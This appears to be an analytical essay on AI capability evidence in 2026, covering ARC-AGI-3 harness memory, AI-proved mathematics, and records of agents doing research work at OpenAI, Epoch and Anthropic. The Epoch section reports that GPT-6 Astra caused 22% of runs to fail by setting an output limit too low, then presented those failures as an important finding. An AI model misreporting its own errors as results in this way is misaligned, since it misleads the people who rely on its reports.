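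When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called it scandalous that a model which had refuted mathematical conjectures scored 7.8% on simple games. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 reached 30%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%.

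| Version | Released | Usual time for a person | Early score by a language model | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes | a few percent | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | a few minutes, at most about 20 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% |

### What a model may remember between moves

Scores on the third version jumped because both the models and their memory improved, and these two causes are easy to confuse. A language model plays through a harness, a program that shows it each frame and passes on its moves. Bigio and Sanders found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When the record grew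 too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

Turning on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with no change to the model itself. One setting keeps the model's reasoning, and the other summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, the model wrote only a sixth as much.

The designers of a harness can do some of the model's thinking for it, as happened when researchers built one around a few of the public games. With that harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet objects to harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them with the cost.

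ARC Prize now publishes results for both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these for the 55 games it uses to test commercial models:

| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, reasoning kept | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
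| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did well when it had a good memory of the game, even if it reasoned little before each move, and did far worse without one, even when it reasoned the most. The same gap remains in the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when it keeps its reasoning and 70.3% when it doesn't. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score on the standard harness, at 81.2%.

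The setup that keeps the reasoning seems fairer for comparing models with people, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with only its own notes. That standard is demanding, but it is a useful measure of how well a model can write down what it has learned for a reader with no memory of it.

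At its maximum setting with its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they solved a game.

However, the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

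### How new the games really were

Memory accounts for part of the rise from 0.5% to 99.9% in under six months, but Astra also scored 62.7% on the standard harness, more than a hundred times the launch score. One possibility is that the models became better at learning unfamiliar things in general. Another is that developers trained them on large numbers of invented games, which the foundation had warned about at launch.

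Scores on ARC-AGI-2 don't predict success on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores only slightly higher on ARC-AGI-2, at 83.9%, but scores 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Differences in the harness may explain some of this gap. Still, a model can evidently become good at inferring rules from examples without becoming good at discovering them through action, so progress on one kind of unfamiliar task need not carry over to another.

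Other games provide some independent evidence. In 2025, people who doubted that AGI was near often pointed out that language models could not finish Pokémon, a game for children. Bigio and Sanders report that GPT-5.6 Sol has since finished Pokémon FireRed using only the picture on the screen. The same model beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The web is full of advice on Pokémon and on the first Slay the Spire, so neither game was as unfamiliar to the model as ARC's games. But both are much longer than ARC's games, and nobody designed them as tests of AI.

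The private ARC games remain good evidence that the best models can learn unfamiliar rules within minutes. Even if developers had trained the models on thousands of invented games, the models still had to discover the rules of these ones. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, since the games are small, always respond to the same action in the same way, and have a definite end. Many real tasks involve people, who may respond differently to the same action.

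### Strange problems in a familiar field

A test called WeirdML gives models unusual problems to solve with familiar machine-learning tools. In one of its 17 tasks, a model receives 1,000 sets of 512 points. Some of the points in each set trace a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are noise. The model has to write a program that learns to identify the shape and finishes within two minutes. It gets five submissions and receives the score and any error messages after each.

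*WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the results into time horizons, the measure METR uses. The horizon grew from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling roughly every five months. That is close to METR's trend, although the problems are deliberately unusual. If unfamiliarity were a serious obstacle in its own right, growth on these problems would probably be slower.

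The estimated hours are doubtful because no people did the tasks. Four language models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need, and their estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's creator separately estimated the time for three tasks, and those estimates were three to eight times lower than the models'.

A smaller finding bears more directly on the difference between length and novelty. GPT-5 had a shorter horizon when the target score was 90% or 95% than when it was 25% or 50%. The suggested explanation is that a high score may require one clever idea and little code, while a moderate score may require a lot of routine code and no cleverness. Both could take a person the same amount of time, but the second would be far easier for a model. If so, measuring tasks only by human time hides how much harder an hour of insight is for a model than an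 hour of routine programming. However, the language models' poor estimates of human time could also produce this pattern.

### New mathematics

Sceptics have long thought that models would struggle with problems whose answers nobody knows, unlike puzzles and games, whose designers know the answers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate work only in fields that their training data covers well and that provide exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It adds that human reasoning has no such limits, and that machines able to produce paradigm-shifting innovations are still well out of reach.

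Mathematical results from late 2026 are the best evidence against the broader forms of this view. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven.

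On the same day OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which had been open since 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two unknowns, and the value of one determines the value of the other. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, a solution is easy to find. The conjecture was that it is as hard to tell puzzles where almost all the constraints can be satisfied from puzzles where hardly any can as it is to solve a famous class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is equally hard. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

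Anthropic followed on December 2 with a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The axis of a rotation in ordinary space is an invariant subspace because the rotation leaves it in place. The problem asks whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal Claude model found one that doesn't, so the answer is no. Computer proof checkers have confirmed this argument, and the Unique Games proof also has a computer-checkable version. Faisal also mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude.

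These results rule out the view that language models can only repeat or lightly adapt what they have read, because a model can't retrieve a proof that nobody has written. The new construction might be called a recombination of older ideas, but so might most human mathematics. The results also count against critics of the composition claim, if those critics are read narrowly as doubting that a system trained on short pieces could find a long argument for itself. METR's scale doesn't apply to these tasks because no person had finished them.

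However, they fit the other half of the foundation's account fairly well. Mathematics has an enormous literature, and programs can check proofs written in a suitable formal language. About 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code in such a language, according to the Xena Project, a group that works on computer-checked mathematics. Checking gives each attempt a reliable score during training. Afterwards, it separates good proofs from bad ones with little effort, so a model that fails on ten problems for each one it solves is still extremely valuable. By contrast, a company that asked for 4,000 marketing plans, of which one in eleven was brilliant, would have to read them all and might not recognise the good ones.

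People had also posed the problems. They chose the Unique Games Conjecture as worth proving because they had spent years working out its consequences. Byrnes emphasised this ability to choose a question with his example of lidar, and METR's tests of research judgement suggest that models are weaker at it. The ARC Prize Foundation is also moving towards testing this ability. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will have tasks that require new ideas, not just new uses of known ones.

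### Learning over minutes and over months

Psychologists distinguish crystallised intelligence, which is knowledge and practised skill, from fluid intelligence, which is the ability to work out something new. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who calculated how METR's doubling times had changed, thinks this distinction explains much of the difference between current models and people. People who are strong in one tend to be strong in the other, but a model can train for so long that its wide knowledge is weaker evidence of how well it handles something new.

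Greenblatt further divides fluid intelligence into a short-term kind, which is adapting to a new problem on the spot, and a long-term kind, which is how efficiently someone learns from experience over weeks or months. He thinks models are relatively stronger at the short-term kind. On this view, a model could master an ARC game in minutes and still be inefficient at learning a job over several months.

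One reply was that training fully explains why models have difficulty learning and adapting over several days. A model predicts trillions of words and then practises on millions of short problems, but it is never trained on such long work. Greenblatt only partly agreed. He thought that people schooled entirely on varied eight-hour projects could probably succeed at a year-long project. They would struggle at first, but would learn from the project itself.

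Greenblatt's critic disagreed, drawing on experience teaching philosophy. Students who had written only short essays struggled with serious long ones, the critic said, and people who do research well have usually finished a few projects of similar length before. But the critic accepted that people need only a few such examples. Greenblatt thought this was the key point, because models are bad at learning from so few examples.

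Both positions accept that practice on long projects helps models, and both expect people to need far less of it. They disagree about whether models lack an ability or only the right experience. The test is whether a modest amount of practice on long projects in one field improves models' work on long projects in other fields. METR's results can't settle this because developers have given models a lot of practice on long projects in software and little in other fields.

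The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AGI later than many of his guests did, mainly because language models do not learn on the job. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he imagined teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions become, nobody learns to play. Patel thought employers using language models were in the same position. A new employee may be of little use for months, but becomes valuable by learning the context of the job and from small failures. A model often starts out better than the employee and then stays the same. He granted that a model can improve during one long session, but it loses most of what it learned when the session ends.

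In an interview with Patel that November, Sutskever said a deeper problem was that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thought that models resemble the first, only more so. Their developers collect every past contest problem, generate more, and then find that the skill doesn't carry over to ordinary programming as well as the scores suggest. He also doubted that a mind must know every job to count as superintelligent. He imagined something more like a very gifted teenager who could be sent out to learn any of them.

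Sutskever's later view is consistent with his 2015 argument from slow neurons, which was about what a network can compute, not how it learns. But it conflicts with the simple form of the transfer claim.

The experiments with ARC-AGI-3 closely resemble Patel's saxophone lesson. On the standard harness, a model makes each move without its earlier reasoning, but it can read the notes it wrote. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% this way, so written instructions worked better than Patel's story suggests. When it kept its reasoning, it scored nearly 100%, which supports Patel's belief that notes are a poor substitute for continuous experience. Its weights stayed fixed throughout. Frieder's contest system works in a similar way. Its agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files for later use. The system scored 75.56%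 on the public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

These results make it hard to maintain that models with fixed weights learn nothing from experience, or that they always need more of it than people do. Astra needed fewer actions than people. But Chollet's measure of intelligence also counts experience from before the test, and the model had far more of that than people did. The experiments were also too short to test the other half of Greenblatt's claim. A game that takes a person 20 minutes has few enough rules to fit in a summary. After half a year at the tennis club, a good manager knows hundreds of small things that no one thought to write down, such as which members will complain if the courts close early.

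The model also started each game afresh, so a perfect score on 55 games doesn't show whether it would get better at the last by playing the first 54, as a person might. A more informative test would give one model a single unfamiliar job for several months, with whatever memory its developer can provide, and compare its rate of improvement with a new employee's.

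## Observations of AI at work

Some AI companies now publish records of the tasks their own researchers give to agents. These tasks come up in the researchers' ordinary work and were not designed as tests. A researcher who wants an experiment run or a fault repaired gives the job to an agent and steps in if it goes badly.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. In October, agents finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, by the company's estimate, without any human intervention. In March they had finished 23%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also gives the rates for tasks of four to eight hours. The last two rows of the table are a rough calculation that fits METR's type of curve to each month's two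 success rates:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished unaided, two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Finished unaided, four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% estimate is much less certain because it depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of 15 minutes. But it suggests that agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

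Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers often call such uneven ability "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman et al., 2026) uses the word for models that match experts at many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple.

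### How OpenAI estimated success and task length

OpenAI had described its basic method in September, in a report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent examines records of researchers' sessions and judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI sorts the tasks by estimates of how long a person would need, without timing anyone doing them. The September results left out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which inflates the success rate if agents do worst at work that is hard to judge.

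The estimates of human time could also be far off. On WeirdML, language models overestimated the time by three to eight times compared with the benchmark's creator. With an error that large, a task estimated at three hours would actually take an hour or less.

OpenAI also reported in September that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. The October figure of 35% counts only tasks finished without intervention. If people had still intervened in the same share of successful tasks, agents would have finished more than 70% of all these tasks when help was allowed. OpenAI changed its method for the November comparison, so this is only a rough estimate of how much help matters.

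The figures could also change because researchers delegate different work. Suppose agents only monitored training runs, with a 79% success rate, and wrote the code that serves models, with a 25% success rate. If monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Such a shift is plausible, since monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August.

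Harder tasks would have the opposite effect. OpenAI's researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found the same trend among individual customers of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the share who made at least one request that would take an expert more than eight hours grew almost tenfold. Grouping tasks by estimated time removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that the rise doesn't isolate a change in ability.

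### The automated research intern

In its September report, OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

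The claim is reasonable on a literal reading of the definition. Human interns need help too, and an intern who finished a third of day-long tasks unaided could still be useful. But under that definition, someone else has already chosen the tasks and made them clear. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers, and people set priorities and decided which results to pursue.

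Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped produce important insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

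### The gap between benchmarks and internal records

Google's account of its own research is more cautious than OpenAI's. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but it does find that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved.

The technology writer Ramez Naam used records from both companies to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. He compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. He found that the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114.

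He also estimated that the benchmark horizon for the leading models was 26.7 hours on September 1, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons must therefore be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's is close to the 16 minutes that a simple curve gives for the company in October. The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison, because they compare each company's internal record with a benchmark estimate for its own models.

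Naam thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program must be able to mark them, while real work is messy even in computer science. He says the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, and cites OpenAI's internal 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts had implied.

The index might be the wrong measure, because it covers more than software and a model's strengths vary by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, so its overall score of 166 slightly overstates its ability at software. But METR's direct measurements, which don't use the index, give a similar result. They put GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is 18 times the two and a quarter hours implied by OpenAI's October figures.

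Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because, he says, it has not published records as detailed as OpenAI's, and he calls on it to do so. An Anthropic lead could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which is based on the leading models' benchmark results, but not the 33-fold gap, which compares the benchmark results of OpenAI's models with OpenAI's experience of using them.

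The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. Someone has usually completed a benchmark task before any model tries it, but at work a researcher may ask an agent to repair a fault that lies in another team's system, or to reach an accuracy that the data can't support. Even a perfect agent would fail at these tasks, and if they made up more than a fifth of delegated tasks, no agent could succeed 80% of the time at any task length.

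A smaller share of impossible tasks would still greatly shorten the 80% horizon. With a success curve as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tests, making 10% of tasks impossible would shorten it 2.4-fold, and making 19% impossible would shorten it 42-fold. Impossible tasks could therefore account for all of Naam's gap if they made up almost a fifth of delegated work. But the same share would shorten the 50% horizon by less than half, so most of the 18-fold gap at that level would remain.

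Part of that remaining gap comes from differences in measurement. OpenAI counts a task as unfinished if a person stepped in even once, including to supply a fact the agent could not have known, whereas METR puts everything necessary into the instructions. METR's human times also come from outsiders. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's code, a task estimated at two hours could take an outsider far longer.

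The two kinds of horizon measure different things, so Naam's figures are a poor measure of how much METR exaggerates the abilities of models. But they are a good reason not to treat METR's chart as a forecast of what a company can delegate. An employer deciding whether to give an agent an afternoon of unsupervised work should expect results closer to OpenAI's 46% than to METR's figure.

### Epoch AI tries to automate its own work

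The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces the index, also tests models on its own employees' regular work, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff. One of its researchers, Anson Ho, had earlier tried to automate his own job, but the attempt failed on every task.

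*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, which covered six models and five categories of task. For each task, a rubric lists what an acceptable piece of work must contain. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over.

A score of 65% was still a failure. If a report must meet ten requirements and a model independently meets each one 65% of the time, it will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. To produce an acceptable report half the time, it would have to meet each requirement about 93% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output if an employee had submitted it.

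Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. On a design task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch's style, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one.

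The mistake in the pilot experiment illustrates why long projects are difficult. Setting a limit takes seconds, and so does asking whether blank answers might come from a limit that is too low. A model that can answer that question when asked may still fail to raise it in the middle of a project, which counts against the composition claim.

Epoch dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but the average score then understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

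Newer models did not change the conclusion. In November, Hong tested six models on real Epoch tasks for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None met the standard for an employee, although the two named in the title had the highest scores on Epoch's own index.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

A model can fall short of an employee's standard and still make employees much faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this effect. METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time evaluators inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

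According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make later progress look faster. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

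METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading of a twofold speed-up, Anthropic without AI would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. The 80% is an informed judgement, because METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that lacked AI.

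Readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted evidence. It also noted that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version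 of the same document had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

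### Speeding up an organisation without replacing its staff

A twofold speed-up may sound as if AI had replaced half the researchers, but a simple formula shows why it need not replace any. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a + a ÷ s)*

If 60% of a laboratory's work becomes ten times as fast, the whole laboratory works 2.2 times as fast. Even if that 60% took no time, the laboratory would work only 2.5 times as fast, because people would still do the other 40% at the old pace. As the automated work gets faster, the other 40% takes up more of their day. OpenAI expects the same pattern in its research, with the tasks hardest to automate becoming the main bottlenecks.

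Agents can also save time when they fail more often than they succeed. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour, and the researcher does the whole task if the agent fails. The average time depends on how often the agent succeeds:

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Average time for the researcher | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
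| 25% | 2 hours 45 minutes | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2 hours 7 minutes | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1 hour 8 minutes | 2.7 |

Delegation saves time in this example if the agent succeeds more than one time in six. But the researcher has to recognise failures, and half an hour may not be enough to notice a mistake like the output limit in Epoch's experiment. An undetected mistake can waste far more time than the agent saved.

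Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once. If an agent accomplished as much in a workday as a researcher, each researcher and their agents would do the work of almost seven people. METR's much lower estimate of acceleration comes from a different company, but it suggests that much of this activity duplicates other work, fails, or contributes little. Extra experiments also produce fewer discoveries on average if they test worse ideas.

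Anthropic estimates, using its own index, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. If that 26% had taken no human time and everything else had stayed the same, the company would have worked only 1.35 times as fast. A twofold speed-up would therefore require AI to help substantially with work that people still lead, for example by writing part of a program or explaining an error. The 26% is uncertain because the index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

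### What records of work can and cannot reveal

OpenAI's records offer evidence of whether people change their habits, which benchmarks can't measure. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. OpenAI reports that attendance fell during 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal channel for technical help also declined, and they apparently didn't move to another channel run by people. Researchers who could have asked an expert colleague evidently found an agent good enough.

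What people say about their use of AI is weaker evidence. In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents, but the trade was hypothetical. In a review of an Anthropic report from February, METR (2026) concluded that a similar staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

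The largest bias in the records is that staff choose what to delegate. They have little reason to give an agent a job they expect it to fail, which raises its success rate. On short tasks, their choices may instead lower it. A researcher who could make a simple change in five minutes may not bother to explain it to an agent, so the five-minute tasks that reach agents may be unusually awkward. That would shorten the 80% horizon in particular, and could explain some of the gap Naam found. A company could measure the bias by assigning a random sample of tasks to agents, including ones its staff would have kept.

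AI research also suits AI especially well. Much of it is programming, the people who delegate the work are experts in the models, and their employer profits from training models to do it well. They can also run agents on a scale that few other employers could afford. The median OpenAI researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices. Success rates in a hospital or a small web business could be much lower, even for tasks of the same length.

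Why people intervene matters more to the composition claim than how often they do. A researcher who supplies a password or mentions a decision made in a meeting is giving the agent information that a new employee would also have lacked. A researcher who steps in because the agent has spent two hours on a plan that could never work is providing the judgement that is supposed to come from linking short tasks together. The tennis club could manage the first kind of intervention by answering its agent's questions once a day, but it would still need someone who knows how to build a website for the second.
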